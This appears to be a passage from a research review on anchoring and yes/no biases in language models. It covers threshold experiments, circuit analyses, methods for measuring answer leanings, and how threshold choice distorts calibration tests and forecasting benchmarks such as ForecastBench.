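The figure for invented quantities may reflect a sensible response, even though it looks like extreme anchoring. Nobody can know the price of a commodity that doesn't exist, so the number in the prompt is the only information available. The Bayesian calculation that treated the Elbe threshold as a hint also applies here. A model that knows the answer has no uncertainty, so it shouldn't move its estimate at all. A model whose belief about the price has a standard deviation of 1,000 should move 96% of the way to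 the hint if the hint is typically wrong by 200. A value of 0.49, as in people, would mean that the belief and the hint are about equally reliable. One rule could therefore produce all three results without any bias. Bose recognises this possibility and suggests testing it with questions whose answers the model partly knows.

Jhang tested thresholds that the prompt said came from an unrelated random-number generator, so there was no reason to treat them as hints. One was 1.5 times the true value and the other was the true value divided by 1.5, which for the Elbe would be about 1,640 km and 730 km. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had an average index of 0.946 on a logarithmic scale. Its estimates after the high threshold were about 2.15 times those after the low one, nearly matching the 2.25-fold difference between the thresholds.

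The newest models, GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, did much better, with small average indices for the random thresholds. GPT-6.1 had already learned many of the answers, so its result is weak evidence of how it handles unfamiliar quantities. Sonnet 5.5 passed the check for known answers, which makes its result more informative. Its index was not significantly above zero.

### Confidence and post-training

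If a model shifts its estimate towards a number because it is unsure, its confidence should predict the size of the shift. Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, tested this with six Llama and Qwen models and 50 questions from human anchoring experiments. For example, they put a sentence about a slot machine stopping on 64 or 79 before the question of how old Gandhi was when he died. The anchors were therefore incidental numbers, not thresholds.

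For each question, Owusu and Feldman scored the same nine possible answers with and without the anchor. They measured the model's confidence by the probability of its most likely answer without the anchor. They measured the change by the total variation distance, which is the amount of probability that moves from some answers to others. It is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if all the probability moves.

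More confident models changed their estimates less, and an increase of one standard deviation in confidence was associated with a distance about 0.04 lower. After adjustment for confidence, the accuracy of the original answer made no significant difference. A model that gives Gandhi's age at death as 70 with high confidence will therefore tend to move about as little as one that gives the correct age, 78, with equal confidence.

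Confident models need not have any special resistance to anchors to produce Owusu and Feldman's result. Models convert scores into probabilities, and the same change in score has less effect on a lopsided distribution. For example, if only two answers are possible and the anchor multiplies the odds of one by 2.7, that answer's probability rises by 23 percentage points if it started at 50%, but by only about 7.5 points if it started at 5%.

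They also report that post-training strengthens the link between confidence and resistance. In the pooled data, the link was close to zero in the base models and clear in the post-trained ones. But the change wasn't consistent across individual models. The estimated effect of one standard deviation of confidence went from −0.055 in the base model to −0.053 in the instruction-tuned one for Llama, and from −0.023 to −0.084 for Qwen. Owusu and Feldman suggest that the base models' link looks weak when pooled because the two models' confidence scores aren't comparable. That seems a better explanation of the pooled result than a general effect of post-training.

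High anchors changed the probabilities more than low ones, and the difference was significant in four of the six models. In the instruction-tuned models, the average estimate moved towards a high anchor on 78% to 86% of questions, but towards a low anchor on only 50% to 64%. Chance alone would produce 50%, so low anchors seem to have changed the answers without reliably lowering them. The control prompt had no slot-machine sentence, so the sentence itself may have caused some of the change.

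When Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman used the control prompt with Xs, high anchors still had the larger effect in three of four models. But in the instruction-tuned Llama, low anchors moved the average estimate by 6.3% of the range of answers, and high anchors moved it by only 2.3%. High anchors therefore do not always have the larger effect, even within these two families of models.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

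Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning reduces anchoring, partly because DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had the lowest indices for thresholds. But the lowest index, 32%, is 19 of 60 questions, and GPT-4o's 37% is 22. A difference of three questions is weak evidence, especially between models that also differ in size and training. Jhang cites a similar result for reasoning models in Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* That experiment simulated price negotiations, however, where the other side's number is relevant information.

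Huang and colleagues also found that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where there was no anchoring. They suggest that other information in the reasoning weakens the anchor's influence. It is just as possible that the model uses the anchor when it knows little else about the question.

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, made a better comparison by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. The experiment tested seven models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, for six biases, with five questions per bias. The questions came from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), a benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. Its anchoring questions describe a decision at work and ask for an estimate on an 11-point percentage scale. In the anchored version, the model first compares the quantity with a given number.

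Of the six biases, only anchoring went in the same direction as in people. Across all the biases, models with reasoning were no less biased than those without, and longer reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias. Kraishan adds that extra reasoning didn't lower anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but five are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

The range of reasoning lengths was also narrow. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens, but at that setting GPT-5.1 used about 118 on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 620. The results show that a short deliberation doesn't remove the bias, but little can be inferred from them about a model that works on an estimate for thousands of tokens.

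Kraishan's questions also had no well-known answer to recall. Together with Jhang's results, this suggests that general-knowledge tests could make recent models look almost free of anchoring but miss the bias in estimates that people need.

### Where in the network the number acts

Researchers can also trace an anchor's influence inside a model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention modules, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward networks, which process the information at each token separately. Activations are the values these parts compute.

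Researchers use activation patching to find out which activations matter. They run the model on a prompt and save its activations. They then run it on an altered prompt that changes the output, and replace one activation with its saved value from the first run. If this restores much of the original output, that activation carries information on which the output depends.

Huang and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten questions where it had shown anchoring, six of them with thresholds. The threshold and the words "higher" and "lower" influenced the estimate only through activations in the first half of the layers. Huang and colleagues therefore describe anchoring as shallow.

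The model's own "Higher" or "Lower" answer had hardly any influence on the estimate. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the model chooses an estimate to match its earlier answer, because the model could work out the same answer again from the question, and then patching the earlier answer would change little.

Circuit localisation looks for a whole set of connections that together carry an effect. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman applied it to four Qwen and Llama models, using 100 questions with nine possible answers labelled A to I. All the anchors were slot-machine numbers, so again none was a threshold. For each prompt, they calculated

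m = score of the correct answer − score of the anchor's answer

A lower m means that the anchor has become a stronger competitor to the correct answer. They ranked the connections by their estimated effect on m and kept the highest-ranked ones as a candidate circuit. They then ran the control prompt, but replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from the anchored prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

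f = (m with the circuit kept − m with nothing kept) / (m with everything kept − m with nothing kept)

For example, suppose m is 4 for the control prompt and 1 for the anchored prompt. If keeping only the circuit gives an m of 3.7, the circuit's faithfulness is (3.7 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 0.9, which means it accounts for 90% of the anchor's effect on m.

The best method for ranking connections gave an average faithfulness of 0.92 to 0.97 across circuits of different sizes, compared with 0.36 to 0.67 for the simplest method for ranking whole components, such as attention heads. The anchoring effect therefore seems to depend on particular connections between components, and probably not on a single "anchoring module".

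In the Llama models, most of the important connections started in the earlier layers, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result for Llama. In the Qwen models, they were in the middle and later layers. Anchoring is therefore not "shallow" in all language models.

High and low anchors took effect through mostly the same connections. When Owusu and colleagues kept the top 5% of connections for each, about two thirds of the connections in the low-anchor circuit were also in the high-anchor circuit. A circuit found with one kind of anchor also worked almost as well for the other.

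Circuits transferred less reliably between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. For low anchors in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit with 5% of the connections had a faithfulness of 0.92 when the researchers chose the connections using that model, but 0.29 when they chose them using the instruction-tuned version. A repair aimed at particular connections might therefore stop working after further training.

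These circuits explain how two options on a list compete, and a model may not produce a freely written estimate the same way. With nine options, the instruction-tuned Qwen showed the expected shifts for both the high and the low anchor on 66% of questions, but with two options it did so on only 2%. A result from a nine-option list may therefore not hold for a question with two possible answers.

The circuits also don't show why the number has any influence. The same connections might carry both random numbers and useful hints, and the experiment compared random numbers only with strings of Xs. To find out whether models process random numbers and hints differently, researchers could attribute the same number to a slot machine in one prompt and to a reliable source in another, as Jhang did with a random-number generator, and compare the circuits. They would need access to the model's activations,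 which outside researchers don't have for GPT-6.1 or Claude.

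## Measuring the effect on a language model's yes/no answer

Suppose 30% of a model's open answers put the length of the Elbe above 543 km, but the model answers "yes" on 45% of runs when asked whether the river is longer than 543 km. Its yes rate is then 15 percentage points higher than 1 − F(t), the share of open answers above the threshold t. No published study seems to have measured this gap directly.

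Some experiments have collected part of the data needed to measure this effect. Huang and colleagues collected 12,000 "Higher" or "Lower" answers from most of their models, but their measures of anchoring use only the estimates that followed. The answers alone wouldn't be enough, because the experiment didn't also ask the same questions without a threshold, so F can't be calculated.

Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, compared models' choices with the models' own estimates. They asked ten open models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" and separately asked for each river's length. The models often chose the river to which they had given the smaller figure, and would have been right more often if they had followed their own figures. The order of the names had a large effect. The smallest Qwen model was almost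 twice as likely to be right when the correct answer was in the position it favoured. These questions compare two rivers rather than one river and a threshold, so the prompts contain no number that could act as an anchor, and the model has to recall two figures instead of one.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) set thresholds at the median of each model's own open answers, and in a further test at the 20th and 80th percentiles. They told the model that the user would donate to a good cause if its estimate fell on one side of the threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. They recorded estimates, not yes/no answers, and averaged the results with the good cause above the threshold and with it below, to cancel out any anchoring.

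### How to run the test

The experimenter first asks the open question several hundred times, each time in a new conversation. With 500 answers, a share of 30% has a standard error of about two percentage points. The "temperature" setting should be 1 for every question, so that the software picks tokens with the model's own probabilities. Lower settings pick the most likely token more often. At 0.5, a model with a 60% probability of "yes" would answer "yes" 69% of the time, which could be mistaken for an effect of the threshold.

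Some models' answers vary too little to be useful for this test. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B 300 times to name one destination for a flight from Indianapolis. Even at a temperature of 1, it named Chicago's O'Hare airport 97% of the time and Midway the rest. The test therefore works best with quantities for which the model's estimates vary. If a model always gives 1,094 km for the length of the Elbe, the experimenter can still try thresholds such as 1,000 and 1,200 km to see whether its answer switches from "yes" to "no" near that estimate.

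The next step is to choose thresholds, for example at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of the open answers, and ask about each in a new conversation. If they were all in one conversation, the model's earlier answers could affect the later ones.

Each threshold needs a "longer" and a "shorter" wording, and the prompt should list "yes" first in half the runs and "no" first in the other half. If letters stand for the answers, their meanings should be switched too. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) reports that swapping the meanings of A and B strongly affected the probability a model gave to the same answer, and therefore assigns the letters at random. Five thresholds, two wordings and two orders make 20 prompts for each quantity.

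Finally, the experimenter plots the share of answers that put the quantity above the threshold against 1 − F(t). If the two always match, the points lie on the diagonal. The share should also never increase as the threshold rises. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) applies the same rule to the probabilities models give for nested events.

### Exact probabilities from digits

A model that writes numbers one digit at a time already contains an exact value for 1 − F(t). Yan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels*, show how to calculate it without sampling any answers. Every number must have the same number of digits, so 543 becomes 0543. A four-digit number is above 0543 in one of these cases:

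- its first digit is above 0
- it starts with 0 and its second digit is above 5
- it starts with 05 and its third digit is above 4
- it starts with 054 and its last digit is above 3

The cases don't overlap, so their probabilities add up to the probability of exceeding the threshold:

P(Y > t) = Σ P(the earlier digits match t) × P(the next digit is larger than t's)

Suppose, to invent some figures, that the model gives a 10% chance to a first digit above 0. After 0, it gives 20% to digits above 5 and 10% to 5 itself. After 05, it gives 30% to digits above 4 and 10% to 4. After 054, it gives 40% to digits above 3. Then

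P(Y > 543) = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.40 ≈ 0.31

The experimenter gives the model the question followed by the digits 054 and reads the probabilities at each position from a single pass through the network. Computing the probability of "yes" also takes one pass, so neither side of the comparison has sampling error.

Yan and colleagues developed the method for use in training, and tested it on two small Qwen models that they had trained to write four-digit numbers. An ordinary model might give a different distribution when it has to write 0543 than when it writes "543 km" freely, so the experimenter should compare the calculated probability with a sample of ordinary answers for a few quantities.

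The method also needs the probabilities of all ten digits, but most companies that sell access to models reveal only those of the most likely tokens, according to *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) instead estimates percentiles from a model's internal activations, but this requires even more access to the model.

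### What the curves would look like

The table gives invented results for the question "Is it longer?" at five thresholds. The first column is 1 − F(t), and the others are the percentage of "yes" answers under different assumptions. A leaning toward "yes" doubles the odds of "yes", and a leaning toward "no" halves them. The open answers follow a normal curve, and the comparison noise is as large as their spread.

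| Open answers above threshold | No bias | Leaning to "yes" | Leaning to "no" | Comparison noise | Likelier answer every time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90 | 95 | 82 | 82 | 100 |
| 70% | 70 | 82 | 54 | 64 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 67 | 33 | 50 | 50 |
| 30% | 30 | 46 | 18 | 36 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 5 | 18 | 0 |

A leaning toward "yes" bends the curve above the diagonal, and a leaning toward "no" bends it below. Noise makes the curve too flat, so it crosses the diagonal at 50%. One threshold isn't enough to distinguish these effects. For example, at the highest threshold (bottom row), a leaning toward "yes" and noise both give 18%.

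As with people, reversing the wording separates a lean toward "yes" from noise. If the question were "Is it shorter?", a model that leans toward "yes" would place the quantity above the threshold only as often as the "no" column shows, while the noise figures would stay the same.

The last column shows a problem with using the diagonal as the standard for a model. The runs of a single model are more like one person's uncertainty than a group's differing opinions. If a model gives a 70% probability to lengths above the threshold, "yes" is the better answer, and the model might reasonably give it every time. A curve steeper than the diagonal is therefore not evidence of bias. Noise could also flatten such a curve to near the diagonal, making the model look unbiased by accident.

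A safer measure is the threshold at which the yes rate passes 50%. This should be the median of the open answers, whether the model draws its yes/no answer at random or always gives the more likely one. The threshold shifts if the model leans toward yes or no, but not if its answers only contain symmetrical noise.

The check used with people can also show whether a model's flat curve comes from a real shift in its estimates or only from bad comparisons. The experimenter mentions the threshold but asks only for an estimate. If 10% of estimates are above the threshold when the prompt doesn't mention it, and 18% are when it does, mentioning the threshold has moved some estimates above it. For a model whose digit probabilities are available, this takes one more pass per threshold.

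### General leanings to "yes" or "no"

People tend to favor "yes", but a language model can lean toward either "yes" or "no". Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, tested 16 open models from four families on two sets of questions. In each set, "yes" was the correct answer to half the questions. On the general-knowledge set, which included questions such as whether an iguana basks in the sun, all four families leaned toward "yes". On the other set, which gave a sentence of context before each question, three of the four leaned toward "no". Adding an instruction and two example questions reversed the leaning in some cases.

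They also tried two methods of correcting the leaning with token probabilities. The first measured how much the model preferred "yes" or "no" when it saw no question, and subtracted that preference. On questions without examples, this reversed the average leaning. The second used the average preference across a sample of questions from the same set, and brought the leaning close to zero.

The successful method relies on "yes" being right half the time. The experimenter can arrange this for threshold questions without knowing any of the answers, by asking each question in both wordings ("more than X?" and "less than X?"). The correction would remove a constant leaning toward "yes" or "no", but it wouldn't make a noisy curve steeper.

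Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, reports a bias towards answering "no". Five models, including GPT-4o, classified legal texts in English, German and Polish, either by choosing between two options, such as "valid" and "void", or by answering a yes/no question, such as "Is this clause valid?" In English, the yes/no question increased the number of answers equivalent to "void" by between 31% and 203%. Braun also asked, "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", and concludes that models favour the word "no" whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

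Braun's own counts contradict this conclusion. Someone who doesn't disagree that a clause is valid thinks it is valid, so "no" answers to the "disagree" wording should be compared with "valid" answers to the neutral question. Braun compares them with "void" answers. GPT-4o chose the "valid" type of option 2,129 times out of 3,394 in English, so it should have said "no" to the "disagree" wording about as often. It said "no" only 1,476 times, and the other four models also said "no" less often than expected. The yes/no wordings seem to have made models more likely to reject the statement, whether that meant answering "yes" or "no".

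For the "agree" and "disagree" versions, the yes-saying formula for reversed wordings, L + S − 1, gives 0.20 to 0.30 for four of the models and −0.02 for GPT-4o, so most of them leaned towards "yes". Some of this lean may come from misreading "disagree", which is harder to process than "shorter".

In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models questions such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. Most models had a fixed preference, some for "yes" and others for "no". Only nine did better than chance both on questions where "yes" was right and on questions where "no" was right.

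Newer models are biased too. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026) gave moral dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and varied the wording, the order of the options and the labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, on a scale where −1 means answering "no" to both a question and its opposite. Most of this bias came from the word "no" itself. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning seemed almost unbiased with "yes" and "no", at −0.08, but had a preference of 0.42 for affirming the statement when A and B replaced those words.

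Using letters therefore doesn't guarantee neutral answers, and a leaning measured in one format can't be used to correct for the leaning in another. Moral dilemmas are also very different from questions about rivers. Since the direction of the leaning changes with the model, the subject and the wording, the experimenter has to measure it on the threshold questions themselves.

### When the model reasons first

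A model that reasons step by step may write that the Elbe is 1,094 km long, note that this is more than 543 km, and answer "yes". The test then checks whether the estimates in the reasoning have the same distribution as the open answers, and whether each final answer agrees with the estimate before it.

When the model reasons before answering, the calculation from digits no longer works on its own, because the answer depends on the reasoning the model happens to write. The experimenter has to sample complete replies and allow the same amount of reasoning for the open question as for the yes/no question. Otherwise, a gap between the two might arise only because reasoning improves the model's knowledge of rivers.

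Reasoning doesn't always lead to a proper comparison. When Lehmann and colleagues let Qwen3 models reason, agreement between the models' choices and their separately stated numbers rose by roughly five to nine percentage points but was still far from complete. In some replies, the model seemed to choose first and then produce figures to support its choice. In others, it recalled different figures from those it gave when asked directly. The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, and replies were limited to 1,024 tokens, so stronger models may well do better.

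*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 more advanced models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether film B came out later than film A. The models reasoned before answering, but sometimes said "yes" to both questions or "no" to both. Sometimes they gave the same film two different release dates, each consistent with the answer it accompanied. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself strongly and systematically on 13% of pairs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so on 0.04%, or two pairs. The criteria were strict, so smaller inconsistencies were probably more common.

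An estimate can also move across a threshold while the model is reasoning. Betley and colleagues reproduce a reply in which Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the number of spots on all living giraffes, where an answer below 40 million would send money to a good cause. Its estimates went from 54 million to 48, 41 and finally 36 million. The donation gave the model a reason to go below the threshold, which an ordinary threshold doesn't. But even with an ordinary threshold, the last estimate before an answer can't be used in place of F, because the model has already seen the threshold.

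A model's answer also may not match the estimate in its reasoning. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), researchers told models how high a probability had to be before they should act, then worked out the cut-off implied by the models' choices. GPT-5.6 Terra followed the instruction more closely than two smaller models, which is a reason to check separately in each model whether the answer matches the estimate. If a company shows only a summary of the reasoning, the experimenter could ask the model to write its estimate on one line and its answer on the next, although this request may make the two agree more often.

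## Effects on calibration tests and forecasting benchmarks

Questions in forecasting benchmarks usually call for a probability instead of a yes/no answer, but many still contain a threshold, such as "Will Bitcoin's price exceed $100,000 at any point before 2027?" If anchoring on the $100,000 figure changes the probability a model states, it also changes the model's score. An error that seems to come from the model's view of Bitcoin may then come from the choice of threshold.

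### Who chooses the threshold

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about future events, so that no model can have learned the answers in training. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), ForecastBench now adds 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Software generates the other half from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and the like. The generated questions ask for

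P(Y > v)

where Y is the value of a quantity on a future date and v is its value on the day of the forecast.

The software uses the latest figure as the threshold for these questions, so nobody has to pick one. For a share price, that figure is close to the middle of what a sensible forecaster would expect, so about half the answers should be "yes". For other quantities, one answer can be much more common. If a question in April asks whether Berlin will be warmer on a day in July than it is now, the answer will nearly always be "yes". If a central bank rarely changes its interest rate, the answer to whether the rate will be higher will mostly be "no", because an unchanged rate counts as "no".

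People who write questions for prediction markets can choose any threshold, and they have a reason to choose a dramatic one, since it makes a more interesting bet. One ForecastBench question asks whether the film *Spider-Man: Beyond the Spider-Verse* will score 95% or higher on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. "Yes" is less likely at that threshold than it would be at 40%. In a set of forecasting questions from FutureSearch, the answer was "yes" for 385 (27%) and "no" for 1,027. Not all of these questions contain thresholds, so dramatic thresholds can explain only part of the imbalance. Language models now write questions too, so one model may choose the threshold that another has to judge. The system in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* produced 1,499 questions.

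Researchers can also choose thresholds to set the range of difficulty. Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, asked four models how likely Bitcoin's closing price was to rise by at least a given amount in a day. The researchers counted how often rises of various sizes had happened, then picked eight thresholds, four from $100 to $3,000 and four from 0.5% to 4%. The most frequent of the resulting events happened 49% of the time, and the least frequent about 6%.

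This choice has a large effect on Brier scores. If a fraction r of the answers are "yes", a forecaster who knows nothing else and always states r scores r(1 − r). That is 0.25 for the most common Bitcoin event and 0.056 for the rarest. A model that scored 0.06 on the rarest event would look excellent but have shown no skill. On the $100 rise, GPT-4o mini scored 0.283 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite 0.284, both worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

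*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) therefore compares models with a constant forecast of this kind. On Polymarket questions settled after June 2025, the constant forecast scored 0.216, which means the less common answer was correct for about 32% of the questions. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on the 1,499 questions written by a model, but those questions may have had a different share of "yes" answers, so its lower score doesn't show that it forecasts better.

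### What a threshold effect costs

Suppose the available evidence supports a probability p that the quantity will exceed the threshold, but the forecaster states q. The event happens with probability p, which gives a score of (1 − q)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, which gives q². The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Even a forecaster who states p can't avoid the p(1 − p). The (q − p)² is the cost of stating q instead.

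For example, take a forecaster whose beliefs about the quantity follow a normal curve, and a threshold one standard deviation above its centre. The probability of exceeding the threshold is 16%. Now suppose the threshold pulls the centre of the curve 39% of the way towards itself and leaves the spread unchanged. The threshold is then only 0.61 standard deviations above the centre, and the probability rises to 27%. If 16% was the right figure, the expected score goes from 0.1344 to 0.1465, an increase of

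(0.27 − 0.16)² = 0.0121

As in the fixed-point model, this partial pull leaves the yes/no answer unchanged. But it moves the stated probability towards 50%, so a threshold can still affect results on a probability benchmark.

The 39% is an assumption. It is close to the 36% that Herriges and Shogren estimated from people's willingness to pay, but forecasting benchmarks don't record what a model would have predicted without the threshold. If the pull were half as strong, the probability would be 21% and the penalty about a fifth as large.

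An extra 0.0121 is small compared with a typical score of 0.19, but not compared with the differences that benchmarks are used to measure. The largest difference Li and colleagues found between any two of the four Claude models was 0.009, and all four beat the constant forecast by only 0.024 to 0.033. If thresholds affected one model but not another, the ranking could change. This would be hard to detect from outcomes. Even with both sets of probabilities for the same questions, an experimenter would need about 350 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of 0.0121. ForecastBench has questions about each generated quantity on eight future dates, and those outcomes are not independent, so an experimenter using them would need more than 350.

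How much anchoring worsens the score also depends on where the threshold lies. If daily price changes followed a normal curve, the same 39% pull would raise the probability of the rarest Bitcoin event from 6% to about 17%, worsening the score from 0.056 to about 0.068. For the most common event, the probability would stay close to 49% and the score would barely change. ForecastBench's generated questions are therefore fairly safe from anchoring when the latest figure is near the middle of a sensible forecast, as it is for share prices, but questions about the temperature in July are less safe.

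A threshold effect can also improve a score. If an overconfident forecaster would have said 5% when the evidence supported 16%, an effect that raised the answer to 16% would remove an error that adds 0.0121 to the expected Brier score. Moving an estimate towards the threshold can also be sensible. Li and colleagues gave the models only the question, with no way to search for information. If a model's training data ended a year ago, the threshold in a question may be its best clue to the current price of Bitcoin.

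### Sound forecasts that look biased

The table shows what the forecaster in the example would state at five thresholds, with the same 39% pull at each. The forecaster's beliefs about the quantity are sound, so each event happens as often as the evidence suggests.

| Threshold | How often the event happens | Stated probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 SD below the centre | 84% | 73% |
| 0.5 SD below | 69% | 62% |
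| At the centre | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 SD above | 31% | 38% |
| 1 SD above | 16% | 27% |

If we asked this forecaster for a range with a 68% chance of containing the quantity, and no threshold affected the reply, the range would contain it 68% of the time. But in a calibration test, events that the forecaster rates at 73% happen 84% of the time, and events rated at 27% happen 16% of the time. The usual conclusion would be that the forecaster is underconfident and should give more extreme probabilities. Inferring the forecaster's beliefs from these probabilities would give a spread 1.6 times too wide.

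A calibration test can also miss real overconfidence. If a forecaster's spread for the quantity were 39% too narrow, the pull toward the threshold would exactly cancel that overconfidence in the answers to the threshold questions.

If the benchmark has only high thresholds or only low ones, the same pull makes the forecaster seem to expect high or low values. For the two high thresholds in the table, the stated probabilities average 32.5%, but the events happen 23.5% of the time. The forecaster therefore seems optimistic if the quantity is a share price, but pessimistic if it is the number of deaths in a war. Two low thresholds would give the reverse impression.

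All eight of Feng and colleagues' Bitcoin thresholds are price rises. A model whose probabilities move towards 50% would therefore seem too optimistic about Bitcoin, even if it had no view on the price's direction. Adding matching price falls would distinguish optimism from a pull towards 50%, because an optimistic model would give rises too much probability and falls too little, while a model pulled towards 50% would give both too much.

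More generally, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that calibration depends on the questions as well as the forecaster. Their example is a set of only the questions a model got wrong, on which any confidence is too high. This example is extreme, because nobody could assemble such a set before knowing the answers, but a benchmark can easily end up with mostly high thresholds by accident.

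We can correct stated probabilities afterwards, for example by replacing every 27% with 16%, but a correction learned from one set of thresholds may not suit another. Subtracting nine points, the average error at the two high thresholds, would turn a stated 73% into 64% for an event that happens 84% of the time. Feng and colleagues tested six standard correction methods on their Bitcoin and weather questions, looking for decisions in which someone would have done better with the original probabilities. With temperature scaling, a popular method, the largest loss from using the corrected probabilities was more than 0.05 on a standard payoff scale in nearly half the cases.

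A benchmark can also mistake yes-saying for optimism. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam. They asked for the probability of the good outcome and, separately, of its opposite. Their measure of optimism, which they call skew, can be written as

skew = P(good outcome) + P(bad outcome) − 100%

Fourteen models had positive skews of 4.2 to 16.6 points, and Cho and Koshiyama call these models optimistic. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had negative skews of −5.1 and −7.7 points.

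The skew uses the same formula as yes-saying, L + S − 1, with probabilities in place of yes rates. A positive skew means that a model gives too much probability to whichever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4-mini, for example, gave good outcomes an average of about 57% and bad outcomes about 56%. In a benchmark that only asks whether quantities will exceed thresholds, this bias would look like a tendency to predict high values. A model can also be optimistic and have a skew of zero, as when it gives a student an 80% chance of passing and a 20% chance of failing but the evidence supports 60% and 40%.

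### Comparing probabilities at different thresholds

Some faults in a set of forecasts are visible before anyone knows the outcomes. If Russia controls at least 75% of the Donbass region, it also controls at least 70%, so the first can't be more likely than the second. In general, the probability of exceeding a threshold must not rise as the threshold rises. Forecasts that obey this and the other rules of probability are called coherent.

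*From Prompts to Posteriors* tested three models on ten series of questions, most of them adapted from ForecastBench, with six thresholds in each series. When each question came in a new chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026 but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. The paper also checked whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100%, and whether two wordings of the same question got the same answer. For nearly every combination of model and rule, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation.

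These figures may make the models look worse than they are. A series counted as a violation if any probability was out of order, by any amount, and the models' answers varied somewhat from run to run. If each of the five neighbouring pairs in a series had a 13% chance of being in the wrong order, about half of all series would fail. Random variation of a few points could easily reverse pairs that often when the thresholds are as close as $115,000 and $120,000 for Bitcoin. Such variation is less likely to explain a 20-point reversal like the one for Donbass.

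When the questions came one after another in the same chat, violations fell to 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. The models could then see their earlier answers and keep the new ones in order. The probabilities were not necessarily more accurate, and the first one may have anchored the rest.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured how large the violations are. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and it exists only if the probabilities behind the bets are incoherent. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a share's return the next day would be between −1 and 0 standard deviations, and a 38.33% chance that it would be between 0 and 1. These add up to 78.33%, but the model gave 81.67% to the whole range from −1 to 1. If each bet pays a dollar, buying the two narrow bets at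 the model's prices and selling the wide one would guarantee a gain of 3.3 cents, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked across the three bets.

Their measure of incoherence is the largest guaranteed profit per dollar. A profit of one cent means that the probabilities can be made coherent by changing each by at most one percentage point, and that no smaller limit would work.

Researchers asked 15 models about 14 events for each of 100 combinations of share and date, with each question in a separate session. The average profit was 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, although more coherent models tended to be more accurate. Random variation explains little of the incoherence in GPT-OSS-120B, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repeats. Asking it about all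 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the incoherence.

### Irrelevant numbers and stronger evidence

Andrews and Sarkar also added irrelevant notes to the questions they gave GPT-OSS-120B. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" significantly increased the incoherence. The largest increases came when the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but guessed "around 70%", and when the user said they felt optimistic. Some notes made the incoherence about ten times as large.

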